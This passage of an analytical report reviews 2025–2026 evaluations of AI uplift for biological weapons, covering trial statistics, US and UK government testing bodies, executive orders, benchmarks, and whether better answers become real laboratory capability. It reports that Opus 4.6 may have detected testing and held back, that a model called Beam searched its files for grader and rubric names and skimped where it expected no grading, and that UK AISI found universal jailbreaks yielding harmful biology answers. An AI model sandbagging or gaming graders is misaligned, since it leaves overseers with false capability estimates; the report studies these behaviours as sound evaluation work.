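| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 | 16 hours over three days | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 12 | 16 hours over three days | 4.3 |

Anterola and colleagues report that in earlier trials, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as many points as the control group on a protocol task, and people with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as many, just below the ratio of 2 that Anthropic had set as a warning. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 to be slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

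Chance may be enough to explain the reversal. Anthropic did not publish confidence intervals for these ratios, but a rough calculation is possible. If the number of critical failures typically varied by about two from one participant to another, the difference between two groups of ten would have a standard error of

2 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.9.

Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 by 1.0, but two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. By the same calculation, the improvement of 1.3 from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview could also be due to chance, while the improvement of 2.3 from Opus 4.6 probably was not. The trials are therefore too small to show that Opus 4.6 was a worse model than Opus 4.5, or exactly how much progress Anthropic made in the following months.

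The group with Opus 4.5 could also spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three. The extra day gave people more time to rest and rethink, which could have made Opus 4.5 look better than it was. But the extra day cannot explain why people with Mythos Preview, who had only three days, did best.

Anterola and colleagues also suggest that Opus 4.6 may have detected that it was being tested and held back. Developers have reported that recent models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated. A model that held back in dangerous-looking tests would make an uplift trial seem more reassuring than it should, and adding more participants would not correct the error.

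The available results give this explanation little support in the case of Opus 4.6. A model should find it easier to recognise an automated test, with its standard format, than a long conversation with a biologist who wanders off the subject and makes mistakes, so if Opus 4.6 had been holding back, its automated scores should have suffered too. But it scored 48.3% on the VCT, about the same as the score TakeoverBench lists for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic reports that it scored 79% and 91% on the two long virology tasks, only slightly below Mythos Preview. Models have also become more aware of tests over time, so on this explanation Mythos Preview should have done worse still, unless its greater ability made up for it. These results don't rule out that a model behaved differently with people than in automated tests. Researchers could test this by giving similar participants two versions of the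 same task, one of which looks less like an evaluation, and comparing the model's advice.

There is better evidence that models recognise tests at all. When Reflection AI examined the records of its automated biology tasks, it found that several models had reasoned about how the grader would score them. Beam searched its working files for names that suggested graders, rubrics or expected answers, but found nothing that helped. This behaviour was not consistently related to performance. On one design task, three models got every attempt right. One had searched its files for clues, another had speculated a lot about the grader, and the third had hardly mentioned grading.

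On a different task, Beam seems to have done worse because it recognised the test. It often assumed that the grader would not attempt one part of the procedure, so it settled for a plausible plan for that part. These answers received little or no credit. Beam was apparently trying to get a high score with less work rather than to hide an ability. Either way, the score understates what the model might do for someone who needed the whole procedure to work.

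## 2025 to 2026: government testing expands

Anthropic, Amazon and Reflection AI each tested their own models in 2026 and interpreted the results themselves. Governments also tested many of the leading models, using access that developers gave voluntarily. The British institute published its first numbers on how much models help novices. Its American counterpart signed agreements with more developers and completed dozens of evaluations, but from June 2026 it published very little about its findings.

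### An American institute with three names

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, ending its requirement that developers report red-teaming results on biological weapons to the government. US AISI and its voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. The new name dropped "Safety", but much of the work continued. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) quotes a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

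In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also has to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure that the United States dominates international standards. These duties conflict to some extent, because an organisation that promotes American AI abroad has a reason to prefer reassuring results about American models, as a developer does.

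The centre also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. A laboratory trial like Active Site's, which cost $1.9 million, would use almost a fifth of the centre's annual funding.

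### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The new agreements brought the number of participating developers to five, including OpenAI and Anthropic (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*).

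The agreements let the government test models before and after public release. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released. It did not say how many concerned biology or whether any measured a model's effect on people, so readers can infer little about uplift from the total.

Developers frequently gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which helps evaluators avoid the refusals that had limited RAND's study. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

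Classified settings matter because a question can reveal a secret. For example, an evaluator might know from intelligence files at which step a past weapons programme failed. If the evaluator asked about that step through a company's ordinary service, the company's staff could read the question.

Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a story from the Wall Street Journal, later cited unnamed sources who said White House officials had told CAISI to remove the page while they finished a new executive order. The removal does not show that the agreements had ended, and the same sources said CAISI was still testing models internally.

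### What Executive Order 14409 requires

President Trump signed the new order on 2 June 2026. Its text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things:

- A classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
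- A voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will receive it before other customers.

Early access lasts up to 30 days, so a developer could offer less. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes this as 30 days before public release, but the order's limit is 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, which may come earlier. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

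The order does not mention biology, so a model with dangerous knowledge of virology but modest hacking skills would not be a covered model. This gap may matter little for the largest general-purpose models, which tend to improve in many fields at once, but it matters more for specialised biological models, for which Executive Order 14110 had set a separate and much lower reporting threshold.

CAISI's biological testing therefore depends on its own agreements with developers. The new order put the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency in charge of the new process, and NIST is only one of the bodies they consult. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, some officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

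The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the voluntary framework could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. But it mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so developers may expect the government to use stronger measures if they refuse to cooperate.

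### Results that stay inside the government

Soon after the president signed the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order, according to the same unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal. By August, members of Congress were asking why the public reports had stopped. In November, AP reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

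That description is slightly too broad. NIST's website still lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, after the instruction to stop. Officials may have been more willing to publish findings about a foreign model whose weights anyone can download. The website also lists CAISI guidance on preparing for incidents while training and evaluating AI systems. Neither publication replaces an assessment of an unreleased American model.

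The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration declined to give key documents about the new AI testing framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them. The two sides had reached an agreement over the lawsuit in September.

### UK AISI's studies of novices

UK AISI published more, though without identifying the models it tested. By the time it released its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, it had studied more than 30 advanced systems over two years.

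In one study, people without specialist training wrote a protocol for a virology procedure, some with leading models and some with the internet alone. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute did not publish the number of participants or the success rate in either group.

Transformer reported that models made a feasible protocol "almost five times more likely", but this wording treats an odds ratio as a risk ratio. The two ratios are close only when success is rare, as the table of possible success rates shows.

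| Success with internet alone | Success with a model, if the odds are 4.7 times as high | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The gain would be large in any of these cases. If the interval is a 95% interval from a simple comparison of two equal groups, each group must have produced at least about 130 protocols. The number of people could be smaller if each person wrote several.

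Zhang and colleagues found a similar odds ratio, 4.16, for novices answering hard biology questions using models from 2025. The tasks and participants differed, so the two figures may be close by coincidence. Still, both studies suggest a large benefit on written work, which researchers had not found in the trials of 2023 and early 2024.

Transformer also wrote that UK AISI had tested this ability in a real laboratory, but the laboratory tests were meant to check the institute's scoring scale and used selected protocols that AI models had written. The tests are evidence that a high-scoring protocol can work for the people who carried it out, but they do not show that the novices could have followed their own protocols.

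UK AISI has published less about its physical studies. It reported that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rates, sample sizes or control group results. The link between use and success is hard to interpret, because a determined participant would probably both ask more questions and practise more. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between the two among their 77 participants with models. Until UK AISI publishes its numbers, the trial by Hong and colleagues deserves more weight.

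### Testing the models and their safeguards

UK AISI also tests models without human users, using private sets of open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, with more than 280 in each. People with PhDs or equivalent experience averaged 38% on the biology set, while the best models by late 2025 scored up to about 61%. On questions about troubleshooting biology experiments, experts scored 44% and the best models scored just over 80%.

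A third set of tests is closer to what a beginner would do. Each question combines a laboratory photograph with a description of the problem in words a novice might use. Models first beat experts on these in mid-2025. This partly answers the objection that benchmarks rely on questions only an expert could ask. However, a beginner still has to notice the problem and take a useful photograph, and volunteers at Los Alamos had struggled to position a camera.

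In UK AISI's DNA design tests, models could find the necessary sequences in online databases but had trouble joining them in the right order. Errors in choosing and joining DNA also held back many of the novices who attempted cloning in the Active Site trial. This similarity is some evidence that the automated test measures something that matters in laboratory work.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests safeguards by attacking them, often in partnership with the developers. It found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. An expert needed ten minutes to get harmful biological answers from one system. Getting them from another, released six months later, took more than seven hours, and UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as great progress but says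 protection still varies between companies.

UK AISI did not name either system. This may help it keep developers' cooperation, since they could be reluctant to share unreleased models with a body that embarrassed them in public. The published results show how the industry is changing, but they do little to help a legislator or customer judge a particular release, because readers can't tell which company's system took ten minutes to break.

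### DualChem and the value of private questions

On 28 October 2026, Scale AI announced DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it built with CAISSI and kept private so that models would not learn the questions in training. The two organisations had worked together under a research agreement since February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the first subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

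DualChem has 600 questions, reviewed by evaluators with doctoral-level training, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, so each might come from either an ordinary chemist or an attacker. Most earlier tests of this kind used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise.

The roughly 30 models Scale tested were right about half the time on average, and the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as dual-use. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not. These results suggest that a model's ability to recognise a risky question does not reliably predict whether it will refuse to answer.

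Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said part of the aim was to find out how much uplift a novice could get. The test is a benchmark with no human participants, so it cannot measure that by itself.

DualChem also provides very little evidence about biology. One of Sehwag's examples concerned making a protein, so the two fields overlap a little, but a chemistry score doesn't measure whether a model can help someone keep cells alive or find out why a virology experiment failed. DualChem is relevant to biology because of its method, which CAISSI and a contractor could use to build a private biology test. Scale has offered to build such a test for any field the government chooses.

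To keep such a test private, Scale has to keep the questions away from the parts of its business that serve AI developers. Evaluators who run the test on a company's own servers also send the company every question. CAISI began work on a related problem in March 2026, when it joined the non-profit OpenMined to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

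### One week with GPT-5.5

Private organisations also test unreleased models. SecureBio had access to two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran its own benchmarks, set the model computer-based design tasks and had three biologists question it for about 22 hours. The biologists had a combined 36 years of laboratory experience.

The newer version scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), higher than any other model SecureBio had tested or any virologist who had taken the test. It scored 64.7% on the human pathogen test and 56.2% on the molecular biology test, again outperforming all the experts.

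OpenAI had switched off the filters that block biological content, but the model could still refuse. It refused so many of the protein design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining attempts. Some refusals contained parts of the answer, which made the scores harder to interpret. The filters also complicated the comparison with GPT-5.4, because SecureBio had tested that model's refusals with its filters on.

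The biologists thought that because the model kept its answers general, it would probably be less helpful to novices but might still be useful to experienced people. They know the work and their judgement is reasonable, but it came from red-teaming, which does not measure uplift. They also did not try persistently to get past the refusals, so they could not say how well the safeguards would hold up against a determined user.

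CAISI could have tested some of this more thoroughly if it had a version of the model without refusals, and it could also have asked questions based on classified information. SecureBio, however, published its scores for a named model, explained which safeguards were active and described where its evidence was weak. Readers can therefore find fault with its assessment, which they cannot do with an American government assessment that stays secret.

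Neither kind of evaluator could have run a long human trial in a week. How long outside testers have access to a model largely determines what kind of evidence they can gather. A week is enough for benchmarks and expert conversations, and perhaps for a written trial like Anthropic's, which took three days. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks for the laboratory sessions alone, so even the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for covered models would have been too short for their study.

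### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced another organisation, the AI Biosecurity Lab. Its first tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. UK AISI tests what AI models can do and how well their safeguards work, while the lab will use AI models to defend against disease, whether or not AI contributed to an outbreak.

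The government will provide £100 million, and two developers have committed up to £200 million more. According to the account in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the companies' contributions are as follows:

- OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing power and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models.
- Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access to models and technical support.

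Nothing on this list is cash. The value of a credit depends on the price the company charges, so £100 million of credits could cost the company much less to supply. Credits are also useful only to a lab that works with that company's models. The lab therefore has less freedom than it would with £300 million in cash, although access to the best models may be worth a lot for vaccine research.

Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will also take part. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. It will work with the public bodies responsible for human health, animal health and defence research.

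Relying on companies in this way is less of a problem for a lab that develops vaccines than for one that judges its sponsors' products. But the lab's broader mission includes understanding and preventing biological threats, including those AI makes possible. If it began assessing whether Claude or GPT models increase the risk, it would be judging companies that provide much of its support. Leaving that work to UK AISI avoids this conflict, though UK AISI also depends on those companies for access.

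### Voluntary access and limited time

Critics of the American arrangements object first that developers can refuse testing. Representative Don Beyer, co-chair of the congressional AI caucus, criticised Executive Order 14409 for continuing to let companies release powerful models, according to JURIST. Developers with the most worrying results have the least reason to volunteer. Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, was not among the five developers with agreements in May. The government can test models with published weights without permission, but only after their release.

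Voluntary agreements have some practical advantages. Officials can sign one in months and adapt it as models change, and CAISI says it drafted its agreements with this in mind. The 2024 agreements have also outlasted the reporting rules in Executive Order 14110. Some companies want the testers to have more power. OpenAI, for example, has asked the administration to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities.

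This is a good reason to keep the agreements, but it is a weak argument against adding a legal duty. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would require testing of some models before release. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but developers can do much of this testing themselves, so the requirement does not guarantee an independent assessment before every release.

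The shortage of time is easier to solve. CAISI's agreements cover post-release testing, so a laboratory trial could continue after a model's release. Governments could also run large trials at regular intervals and use the short period before each release to check the skills that had limited novices in the last trial, much as the Los Alamos researchers suggested. This would work less well for models with public weights, which developers cannot withdraw.

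### Secrecy and independence

Governments have a real reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of which questions a model answered well could guide an attacker, and publishing the questions would spoil the test. But these reasons apply to only part of the results. UK AISI published an odds ratio for a sensitive virology task, and Scale published accuracy figures for DualChem, without revealing the tasks. CAISSI could likewise report which model it tested, with which safeguards, whether people took part and how uncertain the results were.

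Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Rodriguez and colleagues could correct the original analysis of the cloning failures in the Active Site trial only because they had the records. A classified evaluation can contain the same sort of mistake, but far fewer people could notice it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related criticism of Executive Order 14409. The director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models have reached it, so nobody outside the agency checks the decision. The federation proposes using research centres with long-term government contracts as independent assessors, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

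The proposal concerns cyber capabilities, but it would suit biology too. Assessors with security clearance could check classified work without making it public. They would not satisfy people who distrust the government as a whole, and another stage of review would take up part of a short testing period. Even so, a second group of experts could catch ordinary technical errors, a check the present arrangement lacks.

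CAISI's relationship with the White House has increased concern about its independence. Two unnamed former officials told AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more of the influence and money it needs.

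Both could happen. If CAISSI published its methods and results, outsiders could at least compare them with those of UK AISI and SecureBio, and an assessment that was oddly favourable to one company would stand out. While the results remain secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had softened a finding.

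## Whether gains in information become gains in real capability

An evaluator with a week's access to a new model mostly learns how well it answers questions. Those results are evidence of danger only if better answers make people better at the work itself. In two studies from February 2026, Zhang and colleagues found large gains for novices on written and computer-based problems, while Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit in the laboratory.

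Chance alone probably does not explain the difference. The interval that Zhang and colleagues report implies that models multiplied accuracy by between about 2.4 and 5.4, which barely overlaps the pooled estimate of 0.74 to 2.62 for a typical laboratory task. The first range is based on correct answers and the second on the number of people who finished a task, so nobody can say exactly how large the gap is.

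### The dispute after February 2026

Hong and colleagues concluded that benchmark scores may overestimate how much models help with physical experiments. Joe Torres, a senior author on the trial, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. In a review later in the year, Chan and colleagues wrote that uplift exists but "primarily affects digital rather than physical tasks".

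Others thought this too reassuring. Luca Righetti, another senior author, told Hindustan Times that people should not dismiss the fact that any novices had produced a virus, even a harmless one. Active Site pointed to a positive trend across the steps of the work. Rodriguez and colleagues blamed many of the failures on bad advice from models that developers have since replaced. Other critics accepted the result but thought the trial had studied the wrong people, because a trained biologist with a model may be more dangerous than a beginner.

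In September 2026 David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that scientists had not reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology. Few people dispute the trial's numbers, but people disagree about why the models helped so little. The explanation matters because a better model would remove only some of the possible reasons.

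### Why models helped less in the laboratory

Tacit knowledge is the most familiar explanation. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. The trial participants' preference for YouTube over any single model also suggests that tacit knowledge matters. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report from Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Those researchers already have bench skills, though, so part of the reason may be that physical work takes time however good the advice is.

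The results for individual tasks fit poorly with the explanation that missing tacit knowledge was the main obstacle. If it had been, models should have helped least with cell culture, which scientists traditionally learn from a mentor, and most with cloning, which starts with choices made on a computer, but the opposite happened. More than half of the control group also managed cell culture without a teacher. Lack of skill still mattered, because of the 29 people with models whose final cloning attempt could have worked, 17 failed.

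A better explanation for the cloning results is that novices could not tell when a model was wrong. Torres said that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that someone who needs a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. Mistakes also do more damage in a laboratory. A wrong answer in the study by Zhang and colleagues lost a participant one question, whereas a wrong choice of DNA could waste days and make every later step pointless.

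Novices' inability to check a model's advice should matter less as models become more accurate, even if the novices learn nothing. If a procedure depends on ten independent pieces of advice, raising the accuracy of each from 90% to 99% raises the chance that all ten are right from about 35% to about 90%.

Weak elicitation probably contributed too. METR notes that such a trial measures the combined effect of the model's ability and the participants' skill in using it. But the novices in the written study were also poor at elicitation, and they still gained a lot. Elicitation could explain the gap only if it were harder in a laboratory.

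A novice at the bench has to notice a problem and describe it, whereas in a written question an expert has usually done both already. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, acknowledges that benchmarks built from images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. The company instead made a set of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data.

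*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) also tests whether models can manage without an expert to frame the problem. It takes 20 decisions from laboratory records and gives AI agents only what the scientists knew at the time. The agents had to choose the next step, and the researchers marked each choice against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. With a one-sentence hint, they showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

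An experienced biologist could often supply that sentence, and a novice usually could not. The result therefore supports the idea that expert-written questions make models look more useful to beginners than they are. The evidence is limited because there were only 20 tasks, each agent attempted each task once, and a laboratory's actual decision was not necessarily the only good one. Expert wording also cannot explain the whole gap. The UK AI Security Institute found a large benefit when it asked novices to write a protocol, a task that did not require an expert to describe a failed experiment for them.

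The models in the laboratory trial are now out of date, which affects how long the gap will last. Their age cannot explain why the two studies differed, because the novices in Scale AI's study used models of about the same age. Torres told Hindustan Times that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences, an error that badly hurt results in the cloning task. By May 2026, the latest models scored 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about as well as teams of top virologists. The hints in LabBench suggest that models have improved less at deciding what to do next than at answering a clear question.

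Chan and colleagues recommend separately measuring how well people find information, plan, troubleshoot, carry out physical work and recover from failure. This would help distinguish the explanations. For example, if newer models improved people's plans but the same share of people still failed in the lab, the tacit knowledge explanation would be much stronger.

### How one hard stage limits the benefit

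Information can improve one part of a project without making the whole project much more likely to succeed. Consider an invented project with three stages, which a novice completes with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all three is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.02.

The table shows what happens when a model improves different stages.

| Change | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Whole project |
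|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| First two stages perfect | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Third stage doubled | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Third stage perfect | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |

A model that made success certain at the first two stages would raise the overall chance of success from 2% to 5%. The gain is only three percentage points because the chance of success at the third stage remains 5%. The early improvements still matter because they make overall success 2.5 times as likely. If 1,000 people attempted the project, the expected number of successes would rise from 20 to 50.

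Doubling the success rate at any one stage doubles the overall success rate, but some stages can improve more than others. The first can improve by a factor of at most 1.25, the second by at most 2, and the third by at most 20. People who call the third stage a barrier and people who worry about help with the first two can therefore both be right, if one group is talking about percentage points and the other about ratios.

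Independence between the stages is a strong assumption. Suppose the few people able to complete the third stage would always complete the first two as well. The chance of finishing is then 5% even without a model, and guaranteeing success at the first two stages adds nothing. A less extreme case is more likely. Suppose that without a model, 40 of every 100 people reach the third stage and two complete it. If a model helps the other 60 reach that stage, but they are less able and complete it only 1% of the time, the overall success rate rises to 2.6%, rather than the 5% expected under independence.

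The laboratory trial shows this kind of dependence. In the control group of 76 people, 14 completed the cloning task, nine completed virus production, and five did both. If the two outcomes had been independent, fewer than two people would be expected to do both, and an overlap as large as five would occur less than 1% of the time. Some people were better or more persistent than others, and those who stopped attending failed at both tasks. Multiplying the two success rates would have badly underestimated how many novices could complete both.

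Dependence between stages can also work in the other direction, when a mistake at one stage ruins the next. People who can go back and try again have better odds than they would in a single attempt. Gupta and colleagues asked their graders to estimate the chance of success for each stage and, separately, for the whole plan, so they didn't have to multiply the stage estimates. The whole-plan estimate can account for dependence, but it relies on an expert's guess instead of a doubtful formula.

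A real attack would have more stages than a laboratory trial. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, noted in Transformer that the cult Aum Shinrikyo had produced a nerve agent for its 1995 attack in Tokyo but had not worked out where and how to release it. In a RAND podcast (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, defined uplift as lowering technical, operational or motivational barriers, but no laboratory trial has measured the last two.

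### A lasting barrier, or a temporary one

One argument for a lasting barrier is that biological attacks are extremely rare even though, according to Transformer, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year. Stephanie Batalis of Georgetown University observed that having the skills does not necessarily make someone want to use them. Anyone who does want to must complete every stage, and skilled scientists with good equipment often fail at experiments. On this view, models will keep improving the parts of the work that were already easiest, and overall capability will hardly change. The laboratory trial partly supports this, because it makes a gain of more than about seven percentage points unlikely for mid-2025 models.

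The shortage of attackers is weaker support than it seems, because it may show that few people have both the skill and the motive to attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will remove this protection. Some of the control group also completed the core tasks, so whatever stopped the others could be overcome.

People who expect the barrier to fall can point to mistakes that newer models no longer make. They can also argue that a novice may not need to learn manual skills. Chan and colleagues describe a system in which AI agents and a two-armed robot grew cells about as successfully as people did by hand. They also cite an analysis claiming that tacit-knowledge barriers are overstated and that current models can accurately guide someone through recovering a virus.

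A novice with accurate guidance can still fail, and automation has its own difficulties. In an experiment for OpenAI, a robot turned plain-language instructions into a cloning procedure. An improved version of the procedure gave the robot 2.1 times as many colonies of bacteria as the standard one, close to the 2.4 times that scientists achieved, so the improvement carried over to the machine. But the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies as the scientists did, because it lacked much of their skill in handling the samples.

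The evidence suggests that the barrier is partly temporary. Wrong advice accounts for many of the cloning failures, and there is good reason to expect less of it in future. But nobody has shown that better advice would have helped the people who had a workable plan and failed to carry it out in the lab. A repeat of the trial could test this, and Active Site had scheduled one for later in 2026.

### Whether experts matter more than novices

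Those who would rather study experts argue that trained people can use a model's advice sooner, because they know what to ask, can discard bad suggestions and may lack only one particular skill or piece of knowledge. If so, a model would help experts some time before it helped beginners, and a developer that waited for novices to succeed in a trial would notice the danger late. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Hindustan Times that people with an advanced degree in biology might be more likely to be uplifted. The hints in LabBench are consistent with this.

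In the three-stage example, suppose an expert's success rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, for an overall chance of 36%. If a model raises the first two rates to 1, the overall chance rises to 50%. That is a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2.5 for the novice, but it is a gain of 14 percentage points, compared with the novice's three.

The opposing argument is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 300 million people, 200,000 of them biologists with doctorates, and one person in a million would attempt an attack. That gives about 300 willing novices and an expected 0.2 willing experts. With the gains above, the model would add 300 × 0.03 = 9 successes among the novices and 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.028 among the experts. The added risk from novices would be more than 300 times that from experts.

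This conclusion depends heavily on the novice's three-point gain. If the expert's gain stayed the same, the two groups would contribute equally when the novice's gain was about one in 10,700. A real weapon involves many more than three stages, so a novice's gain could easily be that small. The expert's gain would also shrink, but probably by less. Experts might attempt something more destructive, too, and they may be more likely than other people to want to. The argument from numbers is therefore a good reason to keep studying novices, but not a reason to study only novices.

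It is also uncertain whether experts benefit first. In Anthropic's protocol trial, biologists with doctorates who used Claude Mythos Preview made about as many critical errors as the model did alone. If expertise adds that little to a strong model, experts may not stay ahead of novices for long. People who are unusually good at using AI might gain more than either group. Torres said in May 2026 that the field lacked good data on whether models help laboratory experts or these "AI power users" more.

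A controlled laboratory trial with experts could supply the data, but none seems to have been published by November 2026. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) describes the closest work, an experiment with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 proposed batches of eight to ten changes to a harmless, routine cloning procedure. Scientists tested each batch and gave the model the best results before it proposed the next. They answered its clarifying questions but did not suggest ideas.

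The final procedure produced 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA. A change in cell handling improved the yield 36-fold, and a change to the reaction improved it 2.6-fold. The combined effect is much closer to the product of the two, about 94, than to their sum, although OpenAI calls it additive. Many promising reactions did less well when the scientists repeated them, though the final result held up in three separate runs.

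The experiment is good evidence that a model can contribute ideas that work in physical experiments when skilled people carry them out. It does not measure uplift, because no comparable scientists tried to improve the procedure without GPT-5, and they might have found the same changes or better ones. A 79-fold increase in yield also does not make a project 79 times as likely to succeed, since someone who already gets enough clones may have no use for more. Novices did none of the bench work, so the experiment does not show whether a model would help them.

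### What researchers cannot easily test

Guerra told The Irish Times that nobody can test biology from end to end, so even a perfect trial of experts would stop short of making a real weapon. Hindustan Times reports that making weapon components to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. It also reports that a Microsoft team studying the screening of DNA orders worked only on computers, after a warning that making the sequences might look like weapons development.

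Published experiments have not tested whether AI helps people make disease-causing organisms or sustain production long enough to make a weapon. The trials used harmless organisms, which may behave differently from disease-causing ones. Further research can reduce uncertainty about individual skills, but judging the whole process will always involve extrapolation.

A more practical problem is that testing can lag behind model releases. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told The Irish Times that testers can easily detect a jump in cybersecurity ability on a computer, but that detecting one in biology would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". Developers had released newer models before the Active Site results appeared.

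Experts are also hard to recruit. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a study of legal work had used law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Virologists' time is similarly valuable, and there are fewer virologists than lawyers.

Control groups that do not use AI are also becoming harder to find. An interviewee contrasted this with drug trials, in which people who do not receive the drug usually cannot get it elsewhere. Secret use by the control group makes a model look less helpful than it is. If a model adds ten percentage points, and a fifth of the control group uses one and benefits fully, the trial will measure a gain of only eight points. Bonuses for success may make participants try as hard as a real attacker would, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

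Using expert participants would add a further complication, because many experts now use AI in their ordinary work. Forbidding it in the control group would partly measure how badly they cope without a familiar tool, rather than how much the tool added to their abilities in the first place.

### What the proposed remedies would fix

The 16 researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested solutions to many of these problems. Shen Zhou Hong, who co-wrote the paper, also led the Active Site trial, and his team had used several of the solutions.

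| Proposed remedy | What it would improve | What it would leave unsolved |
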